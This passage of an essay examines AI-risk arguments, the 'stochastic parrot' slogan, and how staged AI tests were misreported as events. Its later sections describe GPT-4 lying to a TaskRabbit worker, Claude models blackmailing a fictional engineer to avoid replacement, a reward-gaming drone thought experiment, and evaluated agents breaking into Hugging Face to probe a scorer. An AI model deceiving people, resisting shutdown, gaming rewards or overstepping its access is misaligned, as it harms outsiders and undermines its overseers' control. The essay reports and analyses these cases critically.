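But the preface makes the post sound less related to AI than it is. Yudkowsky wrote about genies of different levels of intelligence and compared wishing to programming a chess machine, so readers had good reason to take the story as a parable about AI. Much of the post is also about how hard it is to write down what you want, which is the difficulty Barnett had in mind. In his reply to Barnett, Yudkowsky said that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about getting values into an AI's preferences. That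 is too strong, because the 2017 agenda treats stating the programmers' intentions as a separate problem and calls writing them out in full "implausible if not impossible".

The same agenda weakens Barnett's case a little by recommending a way around this difficulty. Nobody can write a rule that picks out cats in photographs, it notes, but a system can learn to recognise them from examples, and perhaps it could learn human values in the same way. GPT-4 did something like this. Its success is surprising mainly for its timing. In 2010 someone wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." If he meant it seriously, he expected machines to master language only shortly before they became powerful enough to take over, which would have left little time to use that ability.

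Barnett is therefore right that specification was part of the original problem and that GPT-4 is evidence about it. As MIRI's writers say, they had also warned about motivation all along, though in 2023 they treated it as a larger part of the problem than Soares had in 2017. It is also unclear whether answers as good as an ordinary person's are good enough. One commentator argued that a small error in an objective matters more as the system pursuing it becomes more powerful. Barnett thought this set too high a standard, because *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* asks only for the judgements "you would make".

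About a year later, Barnett wrote that he had been careless with his language and restated his main point. Around 2015, he said, many people on LessWrong expected an AI to follow a slightly wrong goal rigidly to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually act on what their users mean. He noted that this was not identical to the post's argument, so he revised the argument openly rather than letting it drift. The new version is easier to understand, but it is about how current models behave rather than whether people can specify human values.

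### Asking a model about paperclips

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) tested how language models judge the decisions of fictional machines. The researchers had a language model recall the plots of 824 works, mostly science fiction, and turn important decisions into questions with several possible answers. Human voters marked the answers they would accept to a sample of 51 questions, and the researchers scored models on the answers that all the voters agreed about.

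In one question, taken from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI created to optimise paperclip production could turn all atoms into paperclips, including those in human bodies, and asks what it should do. Google's Gemini model, with a list of ethical rules in its prompt, accepted five of the seven answers, such as stopping to ask its creators for clarification and questioning its own programming. It rejected the two that put paperclips above everything else. The human voters made the same choices.

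Unlike Bostrom's AI, the one in the question wonders what to do, as if it had not yet settled on a goal. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledged that their questions sometimes depart from the original stories, and argued that this doesn't matter for comparing a model's choices with people's. But such departures matter a good deal if the answers are used as evidence about Bostrom's argument.

Gemini's sensible answers count against the prediction that any AI asked to make paperclips will take the request literally, but not against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is only about possible minds. The scores for all the questions even fit the thesis rather well, because the model was equally intelligent each time but its choices depended heavily on its instructions. It agreed with the human voters 79.4% of the time without the ethical rules and 95.8% of the time with them. A prompt designed to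 make it misbehave lowered agreement to 23.3%, and adding the rules raised it to 92.3%.

The answers are also weak evidence that Gemini cares about people. Suppose a model is equally likely to care about people or to have merely learned which answers they like. If a caring model would pass the paperclip question 99% of the time and an uncaring one 95% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model cares from 50% to only 51%. On a test that a caring model would pass the same 99% of the time but an uncaring one only 10%, a pass would raise it to about 91%. These percentages are invented, but an uncaring model should pass the paperclip question easily, because the question itself mentions turning humans into paperclips.

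### Which version each critic was attacking

The objection and the replies to it are about three different difficulties.

| What might be hard | Who argued that it isn't | What MIRI's writers had said | What would count as evidence against the difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a superintelligence to understand what people mean | Loosemore in 2013, Andreessen, and Mitchell on common sense | It would not be hard | An AI that interprets requests sensibly |
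| Specifying which outcomes are good | Barnett, who argued that it is easier than MIRI had said | It would be hard, though an AI might learn values from examples | A model whose judgements stay sound when a much more powerful system acts on them |
| Getting an AI to care about those outcomes | Loosemore in 2015, and Mitchell on emotions and values | It would be the hardest part | An AI that still does what people meant when it could gain by doing something else |

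The first critics were mostly answering the claim that an AI would misunderstand its orders. The leading supporters of the AI risk argument did not make that claim, though the stories about genies and brooms made it easy to think they did. Those critics can now point to language models that understand requests very well, but supporters had already granted that a superintelligence would understand them.

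Evidence against the stronger version would have to come from situations where doing what people meant and doing what training rewarded lead to different actions. The AI would need a real opportunity to benefit from ignoring people's intentions, and no reason to suspect a test. If it still did what people meant, and more capable systems did too, that would be good evidence that the usual training methods produce AI that cares about their intentions. Such a test may be hard to set up, because a capable AI may notice that the situation is artificial. Researchers could also look inside the network for signs that its choices depend on what people want and not on what they will reward.

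Those who say that language models don't care need evidence as well. In the discussion of Barnett's post, one researcher asked how Yudkowsky knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences rather than had them, and what observation could show that he was wrong. A participant who shared Yudkowsky's doubts answered that a complete simulation of a human brain would convince them that an AI cared about something. No language model could meet that standard, however well it behaved. The participant suggested that other systems might qualify if they were roughly as capable as people and could act on their own, but did not say what such a system would have to do.

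## "Stochastic parrots" and "just autocomplete": how sceptical slogans changed

In the discussion of Barnett's post, some people thought that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Two popular slogans, that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" and that it is "just autocomplete", extend that doubt to everything the model does. "Stochastic" means random but following a probability distribution. People often use these slogans to argue that language models are too limited to be dangerous, although the paper that introduced the term "stochastic parrot" warned about their dangers.

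### What the 2021 paper argued

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models had become too big. They used "language model" to mean a system trained to predict text by estimating how likely a word or character is given the text around it. Much of the paper is about the drawbacks of making these systems larger. One training procedure had emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives and Sudan to suffer environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for their languages.

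"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that a huge collection of web pages doesn't represent everyone. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of American Reddit users in a 2016 survey were men. Filtering can make the imbalance worse. The makers of one collection discarded every page containing one of about 400 "bad" words, which probably also removed many pages by and for gay and transgender people. Models pick up the prejudices in such data and can amplify them, so the paper recommends collecting only as much text as people can document.

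The parrot appears in a later section about how readers automatically form an idea of who wrote a text and what that person meant. Bender and colleagues argued that people do the same with a language model's output, although nobody meant anything by it. They described a model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by how likely the forms are to occur together, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

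"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns that people will trust fluent text that nobody is accountable for. It gives the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after machine translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew.

The definition of a "stochastic parrot" doesn't imply that a model only copies. Stitching old pieces together can produce a new sentence, especially if the pieces are as short as single words. But the word "haphazardly" suggests that the results will often be poor. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also states that language models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". That could mean some tasks are beyond models, or it could apply to any task a model turns out to do well. The text therefore gives some support to people who cite it as evidence that models can't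 do much.

### The octopus on the cable

The claim about meaning comes from an earlier paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), in which Bender and Koller (2020) set it out formally. The claim had already been the subject of a long Twitter argument in 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate. Bender and Koller's argument has four steps.

1. The form of language is the part we can observe, such as letters on a page. Its meaning is the relation between that form and what a speaker intends to communicate.
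2. A language model learns only from form.
3. Form alone doesn't reveal how it relates to anything outside it.
4. Therefore, a language model cannot learn meaning from its training.

They illustrated this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns, from statistical patterns, how one of them usually answers the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. The octopus manages small talk, but one day the other person writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help.

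The story combines a claim about meaning, that the octopus doesn't know what "bear" refers to, with a prediction about ability, that its advice will be useless. The octopus has read only two people's messages, whereas a model trained on much of the web has read thousands of accounts of bears, sticks and improvised weapons. It might recombine them into good advice without knowing what a bear is, at least in Bender and Koller's sense of knowing. The prediction would then be wrong for that model even if the claim about meaning were right. In lecture slides, Bender (2025) summarised the story without the bear and concluded only that the octopus learns patterns in form. Slides have to be short, so the omission doesn't show that she had given up the prediction.

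Critics of the argument usually do best to question its third step. A table of distances between cities contains no map, but you can use it to work out where the cities lie relative to one another. The resulting map might be upside down or a mirror image, and it wouldn't explain what a city is. Similarly, the patterns in a large body of text may reveal a good deal about how things in the world are related. Bender and Koller can answer that this is still not meaning, because they define meaning in terms of a speaker's intentions. That definition makes their conclusion hard to avoid, but it also makes the conclusion less informative about what a model can do.

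The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) went through the parrot passage line by line. He saw an easy objection to its claim that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, since people constantly share thoughts online. He answered that the data preserve the form of those thoughts without the intention behind them, just as a dog can go to church but "cannot be Catholic". He also considered a model that can look up whether a train has left. He thought this made the model more useful but changed little about meaning, because the model receives the result as more text.

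### How "without meaning" became "only repeats"

Early retellings kept more of the paper. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Lynch, 2022), an account of a talk Bender gave, still covered bias, emissions and neglected languages. In *Phrase*, an October 2022 message to a mailing list about American English, O'Toole (2022) nominated "stochastic parrot" as the most interesting phrase of the previous year. He thought students of computational linguistics had probably heard it.

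OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". The joke turned a description of language models into a comparison with people, and it contains a serious objection, that people may produce language in much the same way. Bender, Costello and colleagues discuss both in *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), an interview recorded in October 2024. One of the interviewers had explained next-word prediction to a philosophy professor, who joked that he also thinks one word after the next.

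Bender replied that people always experience the meaning of language together with its form, while a model has only the form. She thought Altman was belittling people to make bigger claims about his products. She told WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that people do reuse other people's phrases, but "because they're meaningful to us". This is a good answer about people, but to show that a model lacks meaning she still needs the octopus argument.

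The American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. A news report reproduced in Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* explained that sceptics use the term for models that cannot understand language and only "parrot back plausible-sounding synthetic text". Synthetic text can still contain new sentences. Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* describes a public debate on whether models really understand or are "just mimicking training data". A model could also do more than mimic without understanding. A sceptic who accepts the debate's two options has to argue that models only mimic, which is a stronger claim than the one in the 2021 paper.

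By 2026, newspapers were using the word "repeat" to explain the metaphor. According to El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), it means that models repeat their training data probabilistically. According to El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), it means that a chatbot has learned to repeat whatever is most probable without understanding any of it. Both newspapers kept the claim about understanding. But if models only repeat their training data, they can't do anything new, which doesn't follow if they stitch pieces together.

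El País also described the paper as two separate studies by Bender, one that introduced the phrase and another, written with Timnit Gebru, on bias and the cost of training. The phrase comes from the paper she wrote with Gebru. Readers of the article would have no reason to connect the phrase with prejudice in training data or with carbon dioxide emissions.

Bender's interviewers asked her whether a model that creates new text is parroting. She answered that the word "stochastic" covers this, because "it's parroting things back, but not verbatim". She said the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, was a better source for the metaphor than the bird, which undoubtedly has some inner life. Her answer rules out the idea that models only copy, though "parroting things back" still suggests that everything they produce was already in the training data.

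Arithmetic shows that language models don't only repeat their training data. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose two ten-digit numbers, and no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of the sums. A model that reliably adds such numbers when someone picks them at random must therefore be doing more than retrieving answers from its training data. Models do sometimes reproduce that data, though, and Bender and colleagues cited research that had extracted personal information from them.

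The phrase also became an insult. In *Unsafe AI for Education*, Bender said that people who identify strongly with AI took it as an insult to the technology and then began using it against other people. In her view, it is "just a description" of a language model but dehumanising when applied to a person. Wikipedia's wording has changed too. In July 2025 its article *Stochastic parrot* called the phrase a "disparaging metaphor". A copy from March 2026 calls it only a "metaphor" and adds that the term has a negative connotation, so the disparagement is no longer part of the definition.

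Some sceptics have stopped using the phrase "stochastic parrots". In *On flocks*, Salvaggio reproduces a post in which he complained that anyone who mentions it hears from "a hundred AI bros" that models don't work that way. He thought the phrase wasn't worth the trouble when other metaphors were available. His own version of the idea is "systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and operate without accountability". This keeps the point about accountability, which both newspapers left out when they explained the phrase.

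### Autocomplete and what it leaves out

The "autocomplete" slogan is hard to trace to a source statement, because phones were suggesting the next word long before anyone used the comparison to dismiss chatbots. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (Mishra, 2026) lists "spicy autocomplete" among dozens of metaphors for AI, alongside "calculator for words". The two slogans have also merged. In *Humanity’s Best Invention*, Miller (2026) explains "stochastic parrot" as the accusation that models are "fill-in-the-blank" machines with some randomness added, and concedes that this "isn't incorrect" at a technical level.

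When the 2021 paper appeared, even the comparison with autocomplete would have been unusual. Bender recalled in the interview that most people then used language models as parts of larger systems. A speech recogniser, for example, would propose several transcriptions, and the language model would pick the most plausible. She and her co-authors felt they were "on thin ice" in warning about models that write text by themselves. In slides for a medical audience, Bender described the later change as a shift from judging which string is more plausible to answering "What word comes next?"

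A model answers that question with probabilities. It divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and treats the probability of a whole passage as a product:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. During the first stage of training, the model receives a penalty at every token equal to

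−log P(actual next token | earlier tokens).

If the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7. If the probability was 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

The penalty measures how good a prediction is, but doesn't determine how the network arrives at it. Suppose the text is "48,151 × 62,343 =". A network that has never seen this product can predict the digits well only if it has some way of multiplying. A small network might never learn one, and a larger one might learn a rule that works only on easy cases. So the objective neither guarantees nor prevents the ability to multiply. Limits on ability have to come from the size of the network, the data, the computing power or the way training works.

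Writing one token at a time doesn't rule out planning either, any more than typing one letter at a time does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers looked inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. The first line of one couplet ended with "grab it". The researchers found that activity representing the word "rabbit" appeared in the network before the model started the second line, which ended with that word. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different second line that ended with "habit".

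This is good evidence that the model had chosen a rhyme in advance and built the line around it. But the researchers did much of their tracing in a simplified replacement for the network, and their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Planning a line of verse is also very different from pursuing a goal over weeks.

Companies add a second kind of training, reinforcement learning, which the autocomplete slogan leaves out altogether. The model writes complete answers, people or automatic checks score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common version also penalises the model for moving too far from what it learned in the first stage. Its ideal result is

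new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/β),

where β sets the strength of that penalty. To take invented numbers, suppose that only 30% of a model's answers to a question are right, because most people online get it wrong. If right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0 and β is 0.25, the share of right answers rises to 96%. The model still produces likely tokens, but "likely" no longer means likely to appear in human writing.

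Reinforcement also matters for the octopus argument, because *Climbing towards NLU* defines a language model as a system trained "only on the task of string prediction", which excludes most current chatbots. A defender could argue that scores are just more numbers and don't connect words with the world. That may be right, but it needs a separate argument. Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the 2021 paper, wrote that training on human feedback made it harder for him to accept its claim that a model's text isn't grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind.

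### Answering a claim about meaning with test scores

Defenders of AI often answer the "stochastic parrot" label by listing what models can do. The July 2025 version of the encyclopaedia entry states that benchmark studies have "challenged this metaphor" by documenting reasoning and problem-solving. Language models can now write working software and solve research-level mathematics problems, which refutes the claim that they only repeat their training data. But the 2021 definition makes a claim about meaning, which a high benchmark score doesn't directly contradict.

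Bender and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They asked what anyone would learn if a large model could manipulate form well enough "to cheat its way through tests meant to require language understanding". Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", made a similar point in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026). She wrote that people associate fluent language with intelligence and wrongly conclude that fluent models are intelligent. Bender and Inie went further in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), writing that even "the most flawless execution" of a task we associate with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent.

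This protects the claim from test scores. But if no performance could count against it, it doesn't predict any failures, so a sceptic can't use it to argue that models will never do a particular job. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, a LessWrong reply to Mitchell, objects to the statement that models lack the internal operations that constitute reasoning. It argues that the statement must be judged on its own, whether or not a model's operations match those of people. That seems right, and the way to test the statement is to look inside the models, as the researchers did with the couplets, rather than to count correct answers or appeal to definitions.

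Test scores are indirectly relevant to the original argument. The 2021 paper supported its claim that models don't understand language partly with experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from tests, showing how much the models had relied on them. If later models pass tests without such clues, that evidence no longer applies to them. The octopus argument remains, because it doesn't depend on how well any model performs.

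Bender has sometimes blurred the distinction herself. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture in which she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking it a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. In one sense this follows from her view, since a model that produces text without regard to truth is correct only incidentally. But most listeners will take it to mean that models are as unreliable as the toy. Guessing gets about 25 right out of a hundred questions with four possible answers each, so a model that gets 90 right isn't guessing, whatever it does or doesn't understand. Students who left the lecture believing that models answer at random had not misreported her, so she bears some responsibility for that version.

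### What the slogans are used to prove about AI risk

People who use the parrot slogan to argue against AI risk say that models don't understand what they write, so warnings about AI are fantasy. They usually don't state their assumption that something that doesn't understand what it writes can't be dangerous. But the 2021 paper treats the lack of understanding as a source of danger. For example, a man was arrested after a translation system that didn't understand "good morning" mistranslated it.

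It also fails to rebut the classic argument about superintelligence, which requires a system to be very good at finding ways to reach its goals but doesn't require it to mean anything by its words. Yudkowsky made a similar point about sentience in the 2003 thread where he mentioned paperclips. When a model can run programs or send messages, its output has effects whether or not there is an intention behind it.

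Current models can produce new things, so the claim that language models can't is false. If it were true, it would be a much better reason for reassurance than the claim about meaning, because nobody could use language models to build a system far more capable than people, and the first step of the classic argument would fail for this kind of AI. The claim about meaning is better supported, but it has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

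People usually say "just autocomplete" to argue something different, that a model has no goals. This goes further than LeCun's objection about the wish for power, because it implies that a system trained to predict text can't want anything. But a model that predicts well what a determined person would do next can also produce the steps of that person's plan, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for results. Whether such a model has goals in any deeper sense is an open question, and neither its training objective nor its score on a mathematics test can settle it.

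Bender's own case against the warnings depends little on the parrot metaphor. She told El Español that people who say AI will kill everyone and people who say it will solve everything are telling the same story, in which all-powerful machines are inevitable and imminent. She said this story helps companies sell their products. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) introduces an interview with Gebru, Bender's co-author, by asking whether the "apocalyptic storyline" is "a massive marketing scheme".

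A company that describes its product as dangerously powerful may well be advertising it, which is a good reason to want independent evidence, but the danger could still be real. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about the paperclip scenario in 2003, when neither was selling a chatbot. The word "inevitable" also misdescribes the views of many people who give these warnings, because anyone who argues against building a superintelligence must think we still have a choice.

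## Hypothetical cases and staged tests reported as events

People who suspect that warnings about AI are advertising will want to know what AI systems have actually done. A story about an event is more persuasive than an argument, so people have a reason to present hypothetical cases and staged tests as events. A thought experiment can show that a rule would reward bad behaviour, and a test can show that a system behaved badly under conditions someone set up, but neither shows that the same thing has happened anywhere else.

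### The Air Force drone

On 23 and 24 May 2023, the Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference in London on air and space combat. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, was one of almost 70 speakers. On 26 May the society published a summary, Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (2023), which covered his talk under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" Skynet is the computer system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

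According to the summary, "one simulated test" involved an AI-enabled drone that had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile (SAM) sites, with a human giving the final go-ahead. It quotes Hamilton as saying, "We were training it in simulation to identify and target a SAM threat". The drone got points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes told it not to destroy them. "So what did it do? It killed the operator." The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, he said, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

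The story attracted little notice until 31 May, when people began posting screenshots of the summary on social media. Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI took the world by storm* reports that many of these posts did not mention the simulation. The story reached the news on 1 June. Vice's first headline was *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, which is still in the article's web address. At 8:37 that evening, its editors put quotation marks around "kills" and added details to make clear that nobody had died. The Guardian (2023) also put "kill" in quotation marks and described "a virtual test staged by the US military". TweakTown's headline, *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise*, has no quotation marks, but the article explains that this was a simulation.

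Within hours, by 12:55 am on 2 June, Vice had updated its article to report that the Air Force denied running the simulation. A spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, said the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations" and that someone had apparently taken the colonel's comments out of context. Later that day the society added a correction to its summary. Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment", he said, adding that they would not need to run it to realise that the outcome was plausible.

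Stefanek's complaint about context is hard to reconcile with the summary, in which Hamilton says "we were training it" and describes two rounds of training. Before Hamilton corrected himself, the society had also told Vice that he was describing a simulated test. Journalists who reported a simulated test on 1 June were therefore accurately repeating what their source said. If Hamilton's correction is right, either he in his talk or the society in its account of it presented a thought experiment as a test, and some headlines and posts then reported an actual death. Anyone who checked the summary could have caught only the second change.

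The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* reasonably questioned the denial, since press officers at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at a base in Florida. But Hamilton, who led a test group at that base, also denied that the simulation took place. The only evidence for it was his own account, which he has withdrawn.

### What the thought experiment supports

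An example with invented numbers shows why Hamilton could call the outcome plausible, and what he left out. Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites and gets one point for each site it destroys, but its operator approves only six strikes.

1. If the drone may fire unless the operator says no, obeying earns 6 points and killing the operator earns 10.
2. A penalty of 5 points for killing the operator reduces that score to 5, so obeying becomes the better choice.
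3. Destroying the tower carries no penalty, so it still earns 10.
4. If the drone cannot fire without a yes, killing the operator or destroying the tower earns nothing.

Hamilton's story works only under the first rule, but according to the summary, the human gave the final "go/no go", which sounds more like the last one. The War Zone asked whether the drone could rewrite its own limits, and why the programmers had used points instead of making it impossible for the drone to attack its own side. Anyone building the simulation would have had to answer these questions and include an operator and a tower that the drone could destroy. The drone would also have had to learn in training that destroying them increased its score.

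Experts disagreed about how plausible the story was. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023), Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, said he didn't think it could have happened as Hamilton described. Paul Scharre, who writes about military AI, called it a good thought experiment because systems trained by reward do surprise their makers. He added that these surprises rarely involve a system understanding its situation and turning on its controller. His favourite example was a real program that learned to pause Tetris just before it lost, which illustrates Hamilton's point about badly chosen rewards.

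### How later versions treated the correction

Some outlets added the correction without removing the story. The War Zone changed its headline and put the correction near the top, but the article still refers to "Col. Hamilton's disclosure of this test" further down. Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* reports the denial under a headline that contradicts it. It also describes the drone turning on its controller in "several simulations", although the summary had mentioned one.

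TV Azteca's *Dron operado por Inteligencia Artificial mata a su operador humano en una simulación* (2023) reports the simulation as fact, although it includes a social media post from 3 June, the day after the correction, that says only that an AI "could" kill its operator. The article also lists attacking "people and infrastructure in the United States" as one of the AI's strategies. Vice had written of attacks on "U.S. personnel and infrastructure", meaning the operator and the tower. If the Mexican broadcaster was working from that phrase or a copy of it, the translation changed the location of the imaginary attack to the United States.

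The strangest version is in Improve the News' *US military denies AI-controlled drone killed its operator*, a digest of news and opinion. It reports the denial, but a more suspicious passage asserts that "a very similar hypothetical drone attack did happen", calling the attack hypothetical while still treating it as a real event. Shanahan described a similar reaction among people who distrust the military, who answered the retraction by saying that it could have happened.

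Other writers reported the case accurately. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*, checked a claim in a 2 June Instagram video that a drone in training "had a mind of its own", and reported Hamilton's correction. Stratton and Kehrt, in an article for the news site The War Horse, used no more words than the false version when they wrote that Hamilton had talked about "the possibility" that a drone could decide to kill its operator.

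### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

GPT-4 did lie to a stranger during a test, whereas the drone simulation never took place. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested an early version of the model and found that it could get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. OpenAI described the test in March 2023 in a document about the model's risks, and Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around Captcha* (2023) reprinted the published steps. The model messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, and the worker asks whether it is a robot. "When prompted to reason out loud", the model reasons that it should not reveal that it is a robot and should make up an excuse, so it claims to have a vision impairment.

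The published steps did not show whose idea it was to hire someone. Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker* noted that some of the details were unclear, but other writers supplied them. In Stealth Optional's *GPT-4 AI program tricks humans into completing CAPTCHA*, the model was "let loose" to make "free decisions" and hired a human instead of attempting the puzzle itself. In his book *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari acknowledged that the researchers had set the goal of getting past the CAPTCHA, but credited GPT-4 with considerable autonomy in deciding how to do it.

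The story received more attention than ARC's evaluation team expected, so they later published a fuller account, *The TaskRabbit example*, which shows who chose each step.

| Step | Who chose it |
|---|---|
| Hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a puzzle-solving service | The evaluators, in the prompt |
| Use TaskRabbit under the name Mary Brown | The evaluators, who supplied the account, the name and a debit card |
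| Describe the job and offer $20 | GPT-4 |
| Ask the same worker to solve the CAPTCHA on the login page | A researcher, who replaced GPT-4's plan to give it to another copy of itself |
| Deny being a robot and claim to have impaired vision | GPT-4 |

GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by typing and clicking, and was "fairly forgiving" when a command was unclear. The plan failed because the CAPTCHA had expired by the time GPT-4 submitted the worker's last answer. The researcher then stopped the test.

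Hiring a person was therefore GPT-4's assignment, not its own idea. The false name made some pretence part of the set-up, but the evaluators did not tell GPT-4 to lie. It wrote both the denial and the excuse without help. The Independent reported that the model had "convinced a human" to solve a puzzle after claiming to be visually impaired. That is true of the last puzzle, but the worker had already solved an earlier one without hearing any excuse.

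The evaluators had helped GPT-4 on purpose in the TaskRabbit test, to find out what a slightly more capable model might do. The test is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 would deceive someone to finish a job, but poor evidence that it could plan and carry out the job alone. Some of this information may have been available earlier, in a qualifying note in ARC's online report that appears only when the reader hovers over the text. The blog post *Modern-day Ghost Stories* describes the note and says that most of the coverage missed it. The evaluators used a stricter method in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), where people stepped in only when a model refused a task and never when it got stuck.

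### Anthropic's blackmail tests

In May 2025 Anthropic described a more elaborate test in the Claude Opus 4 system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Claude played an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that the company was about to replace it with another AI, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. When the emails described the replacement as more capable but sharing Claude's values, Claude attempted blackmail in 84% of runs.

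Anthropic disclosed that it had designed the test to leave Claude little choice except to blackmail an engineer over an affair or accept replacement. The engineer, the affair and the company were all invented. When Claude had more options, it tended to prefer milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. TechCrunch opened its report by saying that the model frequently tried to blackmail developers who threatened to replace it, and introduced the fictional company in the next paragraph. Readers who stopped after the opening could easily think that Claude had threatened Anthropic's own engineers.

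People who wanted to dismiss the result sometimes wrongly said that the researchers had told Claude to commit blackmail. The researchers had given it a motive, a secret and few alternatives, but did not instruct it to use the secret. Anthropic's follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), tested 16 models from several companies in a similar story. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. Telling models not to use colleagues' personal affairs as leverage made blackmail much rarer but did not eliminate it.

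The percentages apply only to situations like the ones in the tests. If one AI assistant in 100,000 ever faced such a situation, and 84% of those resorted to blackmail, that would still be fewer than one assistant in 100,000. The rate also depended on whether the model believed the story. In another version of the test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in about 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it said the situation was a test. This difference makes it harder to dismiss the behaviour as play-acting, though what a model writes about its beliefs may not be accurate. The tests show models resisting shutdown in some circumstances, which supports the argument that AI systems would do so, but they don't show how common those circumstances are.

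### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This also began as a test, but it became a real event because the agents broke into the systems of a company outside the test.

METR, formerly ARC's evaluation team, published an investigation in August 2026 reporting that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The news agency AFP accurately gave the number as "nearly 700". A retelling that counted all 1,200 as attackers would overstate the number by about 70%. METR wrote that the attack "seemed" to be mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Fortune's headline used the phrase "rogue AI attack", which conveys that nobody had authorised the attack but doesn't explain its purpose. Readers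 who have heard about the drone may guess that the agents were hostile to people, which METR's finding does not support.

The break-in makes Hamilton's general worry more credible, because it shows that AI agents can harm outsiders while working on a scored task. But he originally described a simulation that the Air Force had supposedly run by May 2023, and the 2026 break-in doesn't make that account true. It also doesn't show that GPT-4 thought of hiring a worker or that Claude threatened a real engineer. Nor is the false drone story a reason to doubt the break-in, since Hugging Face itself disclosed the attack and both OpenAI and METR published reports on it.

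## Popular explainers compared with their sources

A journalist reporting on a drone or a break-in may have a few hundred words. Someone writing a long explainer has room to state an argument's conditions, so leaving them out is more of a choice.

In January 2015 Tim Urban explained superintelligence to a general audience in two long posts on his blog, Wait But Why. The first, *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), came out on 22 January and is about how AI might reach human level. The second (Wait But Why, 2015) is about what might happen after that and relies heavily on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has since recorded the first post for its series of course readings.

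In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015), Luke Muehlhauser, who then worked at MIRI, commented on 30 passages from the two posts. He generally agreed with Urban and thought the posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since 2006.

### The handwriting machine

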